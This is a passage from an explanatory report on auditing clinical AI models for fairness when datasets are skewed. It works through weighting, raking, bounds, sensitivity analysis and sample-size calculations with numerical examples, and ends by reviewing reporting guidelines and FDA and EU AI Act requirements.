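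Adjusting for severity can have the same effect. If one group's patients reach a doctor later, their illness will be more advanced, and comparing them with equally ill patients removes the consequences of the delay from the results. Adjusting for how common a disease is can also mislead. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* notes that poor access to insurance and missed diagnoses can distort the recorded prevalence of a condition in vulnerable groups. Resampling the groups to match on recorded prevalence would then leave their actual prevalence unequal.

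On the other hand, an audit that never adjusts can miss a faulty model. Suppose half of group A's visits are emergencies, so that its error rate is 20%. Only 10% of group B's visits are emergencies, but the scribe makes errors in 18% of group B's scheduled notes and 38% of its emergency notes. Group B's overall error rate is then

0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 38% = 20%.

The raw gap is zero, although the scribe does 8 points worse for group B at both types of visit.

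Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison, and choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose. They leave open the ethical question of when it is right to control for differences between groups. A workable rule is to ask why the groups differ on the variable:

- If the reason is age or medical need, the adjusted gap is a reasonable measure of whether the model treats similar patients alike.
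- If the reason is unequal access or treatment, the adjusted gap only helps to locate the problem, and the raw gap is the better measure of harm.
- If nobody knows the reason, auditors should assume that unequal access may have contributed.

Even a gap that age fully explains can matter, because missing a young patient's pneumonia is just as harmful to that patient when the model also misses it in other young patients.

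Auditors should therefore report both figures, along with the mix of patients that connects them. In the original scribe example, they could write that 25% of group B's notes and 15% of group A's contained errors, that the two groups had equal error rates within each type of visit, and that emergencies made up 75% of group B's visits and 25% of group A's. The developer would then know to improve the scribe's emergency notes, and the health system would know to find out why group B makes so few scheduled visits.

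## Correcting a skewed sample and bounding what cannot be corrected

If a dataset contains too few people from a group, auditors can give those people's records more weight. Under two conditions, this weighting removes selection bias completely. It cannot correct for people who have no records, so for them auditors can only calculate the lowest and highest values that a gap could take.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

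Suppose a dataset includes one in two of the older people in an area but only one in ten of the younger ones. Each older person in the dataset then stands for two people, and each younger person for ten. In general, person i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / P(S = 1 | Uᵢ),

where U stands for the characteristics that determine selection (here, age). If mᵢ is the model's error rate for person i, the corrected error rate is

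Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For a true positive rate, the sums include only real cases.

The two conditions are:

1. The auditors have measured the causes of selection. Among people with the same U, those in the dataset must not differ systematically from those outside it, or P(S = 1 | U, X, Y) = P(S = 1 | U).
2. Everyone in the target population had some chance of being included, so P(S = 1 | U) is above zero for every value of U.

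An auditor can't confirm the first condition from the dataset. According to the simulation study *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, bias will remain if the weights leave out a variable related to how often people visit. The vaccination survey probably left out a similar variable, since it was still off by more than ten points after weighting its answers by race and education.

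When people pass through several filters, the weights for each filter multiply. *Comparing existing and novel methods for estimating etiology-specific diarrheal disease incidence* gives each sick child one weight for the chance of seeking care anywhere, and another for the chance that a child who sought care went to a clinic in the study. An auditor who knew the pass rates at all five filters described earlier could weight each person by 1/(r₁r₂r₃r₄r₅), where each rate depends on the person's characteristics. However, the consent rate is often unknown.

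Weighting can help even when it corrects only part of the skew. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* examined a collection of DNA samples and medical records at the University of California, Los Angeles. Patients who received primary care there had over eight times the odds of joining. Weighting participants by the inverse of their estimated chance of enrolling let the researchers reproduce 54% more known links between genetic variants and disease. But these weights make participants resemble the health system's patients, who may differ from the people of Los Angeles.

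### From visits back to people

In the two-group visit example, low users make one visit a year and high users make five. A randomly sampled visit is five times as likely to come from a given high user as from a given low user, so each visit gets a weight of 1/V, where V is the patient's number of visits.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low users' visits (weight 1) | 25, of which 5 have errors | 75, of which 15 have errors |
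| High users' visits (weight 1/5) | 375, of which 30 have errors | 125, of which 10 have errors |
| Unweighted error rate | 35/400 = 8.75% | 25/200 = 12.5% |
| Weighted errors | 5 + 30/5 = 11 | 15 + 10/5 = 17 |
| Sum of weights | 25 + 375/5 = 100 | 75 + 125/5 = 100 |
| Weighted error rate | 11% | 17% |

Weighting restores the person-level rates and the 6-point gap, but it makes them less precise, because a few heavily weighted visits now have a large influence. The design effect measures this loss. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

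design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)².

For group A, that is 400 × (25 × 1² + 375 × 0.2²) / 100² = 1.6. For group B, it is 200 × (75 × 1² + 125 × 0.2²) / 100², which is also 1.6. So 160 weighted visits contain about as much information as 100 unweighted ones.

In the earlier sample of 1,000 visits, group B's 111 visits would have an effective sample size of about 69. The 95% margin of error for the gap would be roughly ±9 points, so the auditors could not distinguish a 6-point gap from no gap. If some of the visits came from the same patients, the margin would probably be wider.

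*The prevalence of diagnosed chronic conditions and multimorbidity in Australia* (Harrison, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) applied these weights to patients in Australian general practice. In the study, 1,449 family doctors each recorded the chronic conditions of about 30 consecutive patients and how often each patient had seen a family doctor in the past year. The 43,501 patients averaged 9.66 visits. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their number of visits lowered the average to 4.54.

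They also matched the sample to the national population by age and sex, and adjusted for people who hadn't seen a family doctor that year. High blood pressure affected 26.5% of the patients in the sample but an estimated 12.4% of the population. For depression, the figures were 16.3% and 8.0%.

Matching on age and sex alone would not have been enough. An earlier study by the same team matched on both but not on individual patients' visits, and estimated that 32.6% of Australians had at least two chronic conditions. The new estimate was 25.7%, much closer to the 23.0% that a national household survey found.

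### Raking to known totals

Auditors often don't know anyone's chance of selection but do have population totals from a census or health survey. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches several totals at once. Suppose half of a group's members in the population are under 45 and 15% are uninsured. The dataset has 1,000 patients from this group, but only 300 are under 45 and only 100 are uninsured, including 60 who are under 45.

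1. To match age, the auditors multiply the weights of the under-45s by 500/300 and those of older patients by 500/700. The uninsured now make up 12.9% of the weighted sample.
2. To match insurance, they multiply the weights of the uninsured by 150/128.6 and those of the insured by 850/871.4. This pushes the under-45s slightly too high, to 50.7%.
3. They repeat both steps until neither total moves noticeably. After the second adjustment for age, the uninsured share is already 14.9%.

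Raking requires only separate population totals for age and for insurance, not a table of age by insurance. But it takes the relationship between age and insurance from the skewed sample, and it relies on the same two conditions as other weighting.

A fairness audit also needs separate totals for each group. National age totals, for instance, don't show the age distribution of Hispanic Americans. To rake by number of visits, which may matter more than age, auditors would need a survey that reports visits by group.

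### Adding unlabelled data from the population

Sometimes auditors have a second dataset that represents the target population but lacks outcome labels. A health system might have transcripts of all its visits but psychiatric interviews for only a few patients. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues use such data to correct the skew in the labelled sample.

Their method assumes that cases come in several types, and that non-cases do too. Cases of one type look the same in both datasets and in every group, and only the proportions of the types change. In the population, the characteristics x of group g's cases then follow

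p(x | case, g) = Σ q_k × p(x | case, type k),

where q_k is the share of the group's cases that belong to type k. The labelled data follow the same formula with different shares.

A program estimates the types and their shares by alternating between calculating how likely each record is to belong to each type and revising the types and shares to fit those probabilities. It also estimates how likely each unlabelled record is to be a case, which yields an estimate of each group's prevalence.

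Each labelled case then gets a weight equal to p(x | case, g) in the population divided by the same quantity in the labelled data. In the first depression example, frequent visitors were 40% of group B's cases in the target population but 90% in the dataset. Their weight would be 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the rare visitors' weight would be 0.6/0.1, or 6. The corrected true positive rate is

0.9 × 0.44 × 80% + 0.1 × 6 × 50% = 62%,

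which is the real rate, whereas the uncorrected audit found 77%. This would work only if the program could tell the two kinds of visitor apart from their transcripts. It would also leave 10% of the cases supplying 60% of the weight.

A second version of the method compares each group's cases in the population with all the labelled cases, so it works even if nobody recorded the labelled patients' groups. In simulations it was slightly more accurate than the first version, because every labelled case contributed to every group's rate.

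Both versions did well in those simulations. As selection grew stronger, errors rose steeply without the correction but only slightly with it. However, the researchers had generated the data from the kind of mixture the method assumes, and they gave the program the correct number of types. Real transcripts might not fall into such distinct types.

The researchers used the second version to audit MutPred2, which predicts whether genetic variants cause disease. Their labelled variants came from ClinVar, a public archive of variants found in patients, which often omits the patient's ancestry. The unlabelled variants came from gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population that records how common each variant is in each ancestry group. The researchers used 851,704 gnomAD variants that appeared in only one group.

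They compared Europeans (excluding Finns) with four other groups, using three measures and three thresholds. True positive rates differed most between Europeans (56.6%) and people of African ancestry (55.5%). Positive predictive values differed most between Europeans (84.0%) and people of Middle Eastern ancestry (82.0%). Fifteen of the 36 differences were statistically significant, but all were small.

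This is encouraging for MutPred2, although there were no correct answers to check the estimates against. The analysis also excluded variants found in more than one ancestry group, about 42% of the gnomAD variants with frequency data.

### Unknown outcomes at a new hospital

A developer may have data from one hospital, where only tested patients have known outcomes, and want to know how a model will perform at another. Ulichney and Coston correct for both problems by multiplying two weights:

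average loss at the new hospital = E[ p_new(X)/p_old(X) × D/π(X) × L ].

The average runs over the old hospital's patients. L is the model's loss for a patient, which measures how wrong its prediction was. D is 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 if not, and π(X) is the chance that doctors tested a patient with characteristics X. If people over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and the old hospital tested a quarter of its patients over 80, each one it tested gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8.

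Large weights make such an estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict the loss from a patient's characteristics and average its predictions over the new hospital's patients. They use the weights only to correct the predictions' average error. If either the weights or the predicted losses are good, small mistakes in the other then do little harm.

The method rests on four assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to test must be unrelated to the outcome. Patients with the same characteristics must also have the same risk at both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of being tested, and no kind can be far more common at the new hospital than at the old one. Auditors can't verify the first two assumptions from their data.

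The researchers tested the method on records from American intensive care units, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patients were real, but the researchers simulated their outcomes and the decisions about whom to test, so they knew the model's true error. Their estimates had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only the new population or only the missing outcomes could be quite inaccurate, although at some hospitals the estimates from one of them were typically off by a similar amount to the researchers' own.

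In a separate simulation, an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether it was known. Every method became more biased as this factor grew stronger. Something similar probably happens often, since doctors order tests partly because of what they see and hear in the room. The method also estimates the model's overall loss, not the gap between groups. Auditors could apply it to each group separately, but only if each group had enough tested patients.

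### People with no visits

All of these corrections need at least a few records of every kind of person. For someone who makes no visits, V is zero and 1/V is undefined. Harrison and colleagues assumed that people who had not seen a family doctor all year had no diagnosed chronic conditions. This is reasonable for diagnoses, but auditors have no similar default for the error rate a model would have on those people if they came in.

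Suppose 5% of group A and 20% of group B make no visits, and the rates of 11% and 17% describe everyone else. If u_A and u_B are the unknown error rates, the rates for the whole groups are

group A: 0.95 × 11% + 0.05 × u_A = 10.45% + 0.05 × u_A

group B: 0.80 × 17% + 0.20 × u_B = 13.6% + 0.20 × u_B.

An error rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so group A's overall rate lies between 10.45% and 15.45%, and group B's between 13.6% and 33.6%. The gap is smallest, at 13.6 − 15.45 = −1.85 points, if group B has its lowest rate and group A its highest. It is largest, at 33.6 − 10.45 = 23.15 points, in the opposite case. The gap is 6 points among people who make visits, but it could be anything from −1.9 to 23.2 points in the whole population. Recording more visits would not narrow this range.

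The auditors might assume that both unknown rates lie between 8%, the rate for high users, and 40%, twice the rate for low users. Group A's overall rate is then between 10.85% and 12.45%, and group B's is between 15.2% and 21.6%. The gap between the groups is therefore at least 15.2 − 12.45 = 2.75 percentage points and at most 21.6 − 10.85 = 10.75 percentage points.

| Assumption about people with no visits | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
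|---|---|---|
| None | −1.9 | 23.2 |
| Error rates between 8% and 40% | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| The same error rate in both groups, whatever it is | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| The same error rate in both groups, between 8% and 40% | 4.4 | 9.2 |

With no assumption about the error rates for people with no visits, the auditors can't say which group the model serves worse. If they assume those rates are between 8% and 40%, they can say, and the range narrows from 25 points to 8. All of the added precision comes from the assumption, so the auditors have to defend it. They could point out that the model's error rate is 20% for low users, who are probably the people most like those with no visits.

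Assuming an equal rate in both groups also determines the direction of the gap, but it is harder to justify. Group A's members may be absent because they are healthy, and group B's because they speak little English, which could also make their speech harder for the model to process.

When the auditors assume nothing, the range for the gap between two groups is as wide as the sum of the groups' shares of people with no visits. Among American adults under 65 in 2023, 26% of the privately insured and 62% of the uninsured had no office visits. The range for the gap between those groups would be 88 percentage points, too wide to be of practical use.

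### Narrowing the range with outside statistics

Bounds are also useful when a dataset underrepresents some people by an unknown amount. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) starts from a diagram of which characteristics affect selection. It then calculates the range of values a fairness measure could take across all populations consistent with the diagram and the skewed data. Outside statistics about the population narrow the range by ruling out some of those possibilities.

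In the depression example, suppose selection depends only on how often people see a doctor, so that the measured true positive rates of 80% for frequent visitors and 50% for rare visitors are correct. Without knowing each group's mix of frequent and rare visitors, the auditors can say only that each group's rate is between 50% and 80%, so the gap between groups could be as large as 30 points in either direction.

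Now suppose a health survey finds that between 85% and 95% of group A's depressed members are frequent visitors, and between 30% and 50% of group B's. Group A's true positive rate must then be between 75.5% and 78.5%, and group B's between 59% and 65%. The gap is therefore between 10.5 and 19.5 points (the actual gap is 15). For the survey, researchers only have to ask a random sample of people about depression and doctor visits, without running the model on anyone.

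### A bound on the model's overall loss

Liu and colleagues address a situation in which ordinary weighting fails because auditors know only some of the causes of selection in enough detail. They call these known causes Ũ. For age, for instance, auditors may have individual data from both the dataset and the population. For the remaining causes, U*, they have individual values only in the dataset. Disability might be one of these, with nothing but a national average to compare it with. The bound is

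average loss in the population ≤ E[ w × φ × ℓ | S = 1 ].

Its three terms are:

- ℓ is the model's loss for one patient in the dataset. The experiments used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
- w = p(Ũ) / p(Ũ | S = 1) is an ordinary weight for the known causes. If older people are 1.5 times as common in the population as in the dataset, each older patient gets a weight of 1.5.
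- φ = max p(X, Y | Ũ, u*, S = 1) / p(X, Y | Ũ, S = 1) allows for the other causes. The maximum is taken over every possible value u* of those causes, so φ is how much more common this kind of patient could be if everyone had the value that makes such patients most common.

Suppose 20% of the disabled older patients in the dataset have heart disease, compared with 8% of the other older patients and 10% of older patients overall. If we ignore the model's other inputs, φ is 20/10, or 2, for an older patient with heart disease and 92/90, or about 1.02, for one without. If w is 1.5, the loss for the patient with heart disease is multiplied by 3.

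The calculation treats every older person as disabled when counting the sick, and nobody as disabled when counting the healthy. No real population could be like that, so the bound tends to be too high. If its assumptions hold, the bound can't be too low, because the true frequency of each kind of patient in the population is an average over the values of U*, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

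The assumptions resemble those for weighting. Ũ and U* together must include every cause of selection, and every kind of patient in the population must also occur in the dataset. To find U*, a program searches the recorded variables for those needed to make the dataset's averages match the population's. It identified these variables fairly well in simulations.

The main test used 255,612 participants in All of Us as the target population. The researchers simulated selection by characteristics such as income, insurance and age, trained models on the selected people, and measured the models' true loss on all participants. The bound held in 97% of tasks. Allowing for a small tolerance, estimates from weighting by the known causes of selection were at least as high as the true loss in 82% of tasks, and estimates from raking were in 79%.

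That comparison favours the bound, because a weighted estimate aims at the true loss and will often fall a little below it. On average, the weighted estimates were only about 0.01 too low, while the bound was 0.06 too high. That excess is considerable, given that the researchers chose tasks in which selection made the model's loss at least 0.03 higher in the population than in the dataset. The bound's design effect was about 26, so 1,000 records were about as informative as 38 from a simple random sample. The bound best suits a cautious buyer who wants to know how badly a model could perform.

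Liu and colleagues then tested the methods on real selection, using MIMIC-IV, which holds records from one Boston hospital, as the dataset and All of Us as the target. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could measure the true loss in All of Us. The bound was close to it, and the weighting methods were much less accurate. For a model predicting death within eight hours, they had no outcomes in the target. Judging by the bound, the model would probably do worse there, which they found plausible because earlier studies had reported that models of hospital deaths often transfer poorly.

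The researchers describe All of Us as nationally representative, but its participants are volunteers. They also removed people without linked medical records or physical measurements, who are probably more likely to lack regular care. *To weight or not to weight?* notes that many collections of this kind have unknown selection probabilities and a poorly defined source population. A bound that holds for All of Us might therefore be too low for the United States.

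The bound also applies to the model's overall loss and doesn't limit the gap between groups. To bound the gap, auditors would need an upper bound on one group's loss and a lower bound on the other's. This should be possible in principle, since replacing the maximum in φ with a minimum gives a lower bound, but Liu and colleagues leave subgroup bounds to future work.

### How much selection would overturn the result

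Auditors who can't justify a particular range for the unknown values can ask how extreme those values would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Fawkes and colleagues apply it to fairness measures in three steps:

1. They draw a diagram of how the dataset might differ from the target population.
2. They choose a number that describes the size of the problem, such as P(S = 0), the share of the population missing from the dataset.
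3. For several values of that number, a program searches for the highest and lowest value that the fairness measure could take.

Even a small missing share of the population can make a group's true positive rate very uncertain. Suppose a population has 10,000 people, and the dataset includes 100 real cases from one group, of which the model flags 75. If 5% of the population is missing, in the worst case all 500 missing people are cases from that group. The group's true positive rate could then be anywhere from 75/600 to 575/600, or from 12.5% to 96%, depending on how many of them the model would flag. If a census showed that only 50 of the missing people belonged to the group, the range would shrink to between 50% and 83%. Counting the missing people by group can therefore narrow the range even when nothing is known about their health.

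Assumptions can also narrow a range too much. Fawkes and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of a model that predicts reoffending, whose outcome labels are partly wrong because some people reoffend without being caught. When they added the assumption that these labelling errors depended only on a person's group and true outcome, the range for the model's false negative rate shrank to a single value. If the assumption were wrong, that value would be misleading. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others later, so that auditors can see which ones most affect the result.

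In the visit example, the gap between the groups is

3.15 + 0.20 × u_B − 0.05 × u_A

percentage points. Even if the model made no errors at all for group B's absent members, it would have to make errors on 63% of visits by group A's absent members before the gap disappeared. Since its error rate for low users is 20%, the auditors can be fairly confident that the model serves group B worse. They can be much less confident about the size of the gap. If u_B were 60% and u_A were 10%, it would be 14.7 points, more than twice what they measured among people who see a doctor.

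## Testing on the people who were missing and reporting the audit

In the visit example, the gap between the groups could be from −1.9 to 23.2 points, because nobody had tested the model on people with no visits. Auditors can narrow that range by recording some of those people.

Suppose they pick 300 names at random from the members of group B who made no visits in the past year, and offer each a free appointment. Half of them come, and the model makes errors on 30% of their visits. The error rate for all of group B's absent members is then at least 15%, if the model would make no errors for those who stayed away, and at most 65%, if it would always make errors for them. Even with nothing known about group A's absent members, the gap is now at least

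3.15 + 0.20 × 15 − 0.05 × 100 = 1.15 points

and at most 3.15 + 0.20 × 65 = 16.15 points. Chance could move either end by about 0.7 points, because only 150 people came. If the auditors had precise error rates for everyone else, these 150 recordings would be enough to show that the model serves group B worse.

An appointment arranged for a study differs from one that a sick person asks for, so the auditors would still have to argue that the model's error rate would be similar in both.

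### Designing the new sample

The new sample should include sites that contributed nothing to the original dataset. A model may depend on one clinic's microphones or on how its doctors phrase things, and a test at the same clinic can't reveal that. Auditors should also choose sites where the people missing from that dataset get care, such as health centres, emergency departments or the village meeting places where the DISPLACE-M health workers made their recordings.

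Small groups need a larger share of the sample than of the population. Suppose 80,000 patients belong to group A and 20,000 to group B. A simple random sample of 4,000 would include only about 800 from group B. If the auditors take 2,000 from each group, they sample one in 40 members of group A and one in 10 members of group B. They don't need to correct for these different sampling rates when they calculate the error rate within each group.

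The overall error rate does need weighting. If the error rate is 11% in group A and 17% in group B, the unweighted sample gives 14%, but the population's rate is 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 17% = 12.2%. Anyone who knows the sampling rates can calculate this by giving each member of group A a weight of 40 and each member of group B a weight of 10. If the auditors also over-sample people who rarely visit within a group, they need the sampling rates to calculate that group's error rate correctly too.

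Sampling rates can also reduce the amount of labelling needed. In the first depression example, a psychiatrist interviewed all 1,000 patients, but could instead interview the 230 flagged patients and a random fifth of the 770 others, which is 154 people. About 10 of those 154 would have depression, and each would stand for five, giving 50 missed cases and the correct true positive rate of 75%. But the estimated rate would depend heavily on those 10 people, and chance could put it between about 66% and 87%.

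### How many cases an audit needs

To compare two true positive rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximate formula for the number of real cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size. For rates of 90% and 85%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683 cases per group.

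| True positive rates | Cases needed per group | Patients needed per group, if 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 60% | 150 | 1,500 |
| 90% and 80% | 197 | 1,970 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 6,830 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,839 | 38,390 |

Extra cases from a large group only partly make up for a shortage of cases from a small one. If group A has 5,000 cases and a true positive rate of 90%, auditors still need about 425 cases from group B to detect that its rate is lower, at 85%. Even with unlimited data from group A, they would need about 400.

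Testing many groups raises the number of cases needed even further. Auditors who compare 18 pairs of groups, as Ferracane and Konam did, could divide the 5% significance level by 18 to limit false alarms. They would then need about 1,280 cases per group to detect the same 5-point gap.

With only 100 cases per group, an audit would miss that gap about four times out of five, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the model is fair. Auditors should report a confidence interval instead. With 683 cases per group, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured gap.

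### Why utterances are not independent cases

The formula assumes independent cases, which utterances from the same conversation are not. The design effect from this clustering, when conversations have equal lengths, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × c,

where m is the number of utterances per conversation and c is the correlation between the model's errors on two utterances from the same conversation.

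In the conversation audit, Ferracane and Konam had 12,518 utterances from uninsured patients. At an average of about 230 utterances per conversation, these would come from roughly 54 conversations. If c is only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 229 × 0.02, or about 5.6, and the 12,518 utterances contain as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

| Group | Utterances | Conversations (estimate) | Equivalent independent utterances (estimate) |
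|---|---|---|---|
| Incarcerated | 7,970 | 35 | 1,400 |
| Uninsured | 12,518 | 54 | 2,200 |
| Asian | 36,497 | 159 | 6,500 |
| White | 885,263 | 3,854 | 159,000 |

These are illustrations, because the audit didn't publish the number of conversations per group or the correlation. But they help explain why the uninsured group's gap reversed when infectious disease visits were excluded, since those visits probably made up only three or four of the group's conversations.

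Clustering may also have made some of the audit's results look more certain than they were. The paper doesn't specify whether the permutation test shuffled whole conversations, which avoids this problem, or single utterances. If it shuffled utterances, a design effect of 5.6 means the real standard errors were about 2.4 times as large as the test assumed. A difference right at the 1% significance threshold would actually have a p-value of about 0.28.

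Longer recordings add little information compared with new patients. With c at 0.02, 54 conversations are equivalent to at most 54/0.02 = 2,700 independent utterances, however long they are.

The design effect is smaller for a true positive rate, which uses only the utterances that really belong to a class. With about 9.5 Plan utterances per conversation, the design effect for Plan would be 1.2 if c were 0.02 and 2.7 if c were 0.2. A c of 0.2 is possible because utterances about one treatment plan tend to share vocabulary. Auditors can estimate c from a small pilot sample before deciding how many conversations to record.

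Patients at the same clinic also resemble each other. If the correlation between two such patients is 0.02, then 683 cases from five clinics provide about as much information as 184 independent cases, compared with about 411 if the cases come from 20 clinics. Spreading the same number of patients across more clinics is therefore better, although it usually costs more.

### Testing skin cancer models in Colombia

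In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) tested skin cancer models on patients from another continent. They trained five neural networks on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. HAM10000 doesn't record skin tone, so nobody can use it alone to check whether a model works equally well on all skin tones. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of the images show darker skin.

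For the test, the researchers collected the BOSQUE set, 165 images from Bogotá with each patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They compared 107 images of lighter skin (types I to III) with 58 of darker skin (types IV to VI). The models classified each lesion as malignant or benign.

| Model | Positive predictive value, lighter | Positive predictive value, darker | True positive rate, lighter | True positive rate, darker | False positive rate, lighter | False positive rate, darker |
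|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90% | 48% | 89% | 79% | 29% | 41% |
| DenseNet121 | 82% | 41% | 95% | 89% | 61% | 62% |
| MobileNetV2 | 84% | 40% | 90% | 95% | 50% | 69% |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 80% | 34% | 85% | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| VGG16 | 75% | 32% | 97% | 95% | 89% | 100% |

The positive predictive value was about 40 to 46 points lower for darker skin in every model, and the researchers conclude that models trained on HAM10000 consistently favour lighter skin. A low positive predictive value means that many flagged lesions are benign, which leads to unnecessary worry and biopsies. The researchers are wrong to write that it makes the models more likely to misclassify cancer as benign. Missed cancers lower the true positive rate, where the gap was much smaller, and MobileNetV2's rate was higher for darker skin.

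Most of the gap in positive predictive values comes from the difference in prevalence. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lighter-skin images were malignant (74%), compared with 19 of the 58 darker-skin images (33%). DenseNet121 shows this most clearly. Its true and false positive rates were similar for both groups, yet its positive predictive value was twice as high for lighter skin. ResNet50's positive predictive value was 41 points higher for lighter skin. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had also been malignant, its value for that group would have been about 84%, and the gap would have been only 5 points. If the prevalence had been 33% in both groups, the gap would have been 12 points.

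The rest of the evidence is suggestive but limited. ResNet50 found 70 of 79 cancers in lighter skin and 15 of 19 in darker skin, so one image changes the darker group's detection rate by more than 5 percentage points. The paper reports a p-value of 0.095 for this difference. That matches a calculation using all 107 and 58 images, although only malignant images count towards a true positive rate. Using only the 79 and 19 malignant images, the p-value is about 0.27. The researchers would have needed about 225 malignant lesions per group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

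The set is also limited because it comes from one city, isn't a random sample, and has biopsy confirmation for only some of the diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge that the five models are not state-of-the-art. Lesions in the two groups may also have differed in type or body site, so even a real gap in error rates would not prove that the scarcity of darker skin in HAM10000 caused it.

Still, the external test revealed a much higher false positive rate than the original data had shown. DenseNet121 wrongly flagged 35% of benign lesions in HAM10000's own test images but 61% in Bogotá, where the rate barely differed between skin tones. A developer who looked only at the gap between groups would have missed this increase.

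Morales-Forero and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether a model is fit for a new population. For each group, auditors subtract the model's performance on the whole population from its performance on the group, and check that the difference is smaller than a tolerance that clinicians or other stakeholders choose. The rule would reject even a fair model if auditors applied it to positive predictive values and prevalence differed enough between groups. It works better with true and false positive rates.

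Kumar and colleagues' study of speech recognition in India was another external test that reported results by group, and it also had too few independent cases. The difference between patients and clinicians is based on only seven clinicians' voices, however many words each spoke.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

STANDING Together is an international set of recommendations on bias in health datasets. According to *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), STANDING Together recommends that people who use a health dataset identify the groups that matter in their setting, evaluate the model for each, look for unequal performance in other groups too, and report anything they did to change performance across groups.

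The recommendations don't specify how developers should choose among the many methods for correcting unfairness. This is a considerable gap because the methods can interact. When Souligne and colleagues tried combining methods on a model that predicts strokes, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, covers more of the statistics. Under it, researchers should describe how representative their data is, justify the sample size, and report performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups, but they choose the subgroups themselves. Because the checklist only covers reporting, a study with very unrepresentative data can comply if the researchers disclose the problem.

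### What American regulators ask for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. The recommendations are not binding and were still in draft in July 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of guidance planned for fiscal year 2026.

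In April 2026, the head of the FDA's device centre said that developers must train AI on data that reflects the "intended use population" and should validate it in that population, according to MedTech Dive. An intended use population is similar to a target population, but the developer proposes the intended use. If a depression model is intended for all adults, that population includes someone who sees a doctor once in five years. If the model is intended for "patients in regular care", it arguably does not.

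Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025), in *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, argue that regulators don't explicitly consider fairness when they judge the clinical evidence for a device. Ethics boards and data access committees may have examined how researchers collected the data, but regulators rarely see those reviews before approving a device. Shabani and Rahimzadeh propose adding a fairness check to the approval process. This check could include the number of people lost at each filter, which ethics boards are well placed to request during recruitment.

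### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for high-risk systems. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is intended for, and must take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measures and represents, examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

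Article 10 covers much of what an audit needs, including the assumption that auditors often leave unstated. Several datasets can meet the standard together, so a developer could add a new sample of rare visitors to a convenience dataset instead of replacing it. But the article sets no minimum number of cases, no limit on the gap between groups and no test for "sufficiently". Developers also define the intended purpose, and a narrower purpose makes a narrow dataset easier to justify.

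These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set 2 August 2028 as the date they begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which could define "sufficiently representative" more precisely, were not ready.

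A model on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Whether these rules cover an AI scribe depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device.

The requirements could also change before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 10. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that a separate proposal to revise the device regulations would move the AI Act's requirements for medical AI into those regulations. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). Team-NB represents the organizations that check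 medical devices before sale in the EU. Its *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* suggests that such a move need not change what developers have to do.

The omnibus also adds Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect patients, but they could make it hard for outside auditors to repeat an analysis. The published report is therefore more important, because it may be the only lasting record of how the model performed for each group.

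### What an audit report must state

A reader needs seven pieces of information to judge an audit. The examples below come from an imaginary audit of the scribe in the visit example. It includes 2,000 patients from each group and the follow-up of 300 people.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
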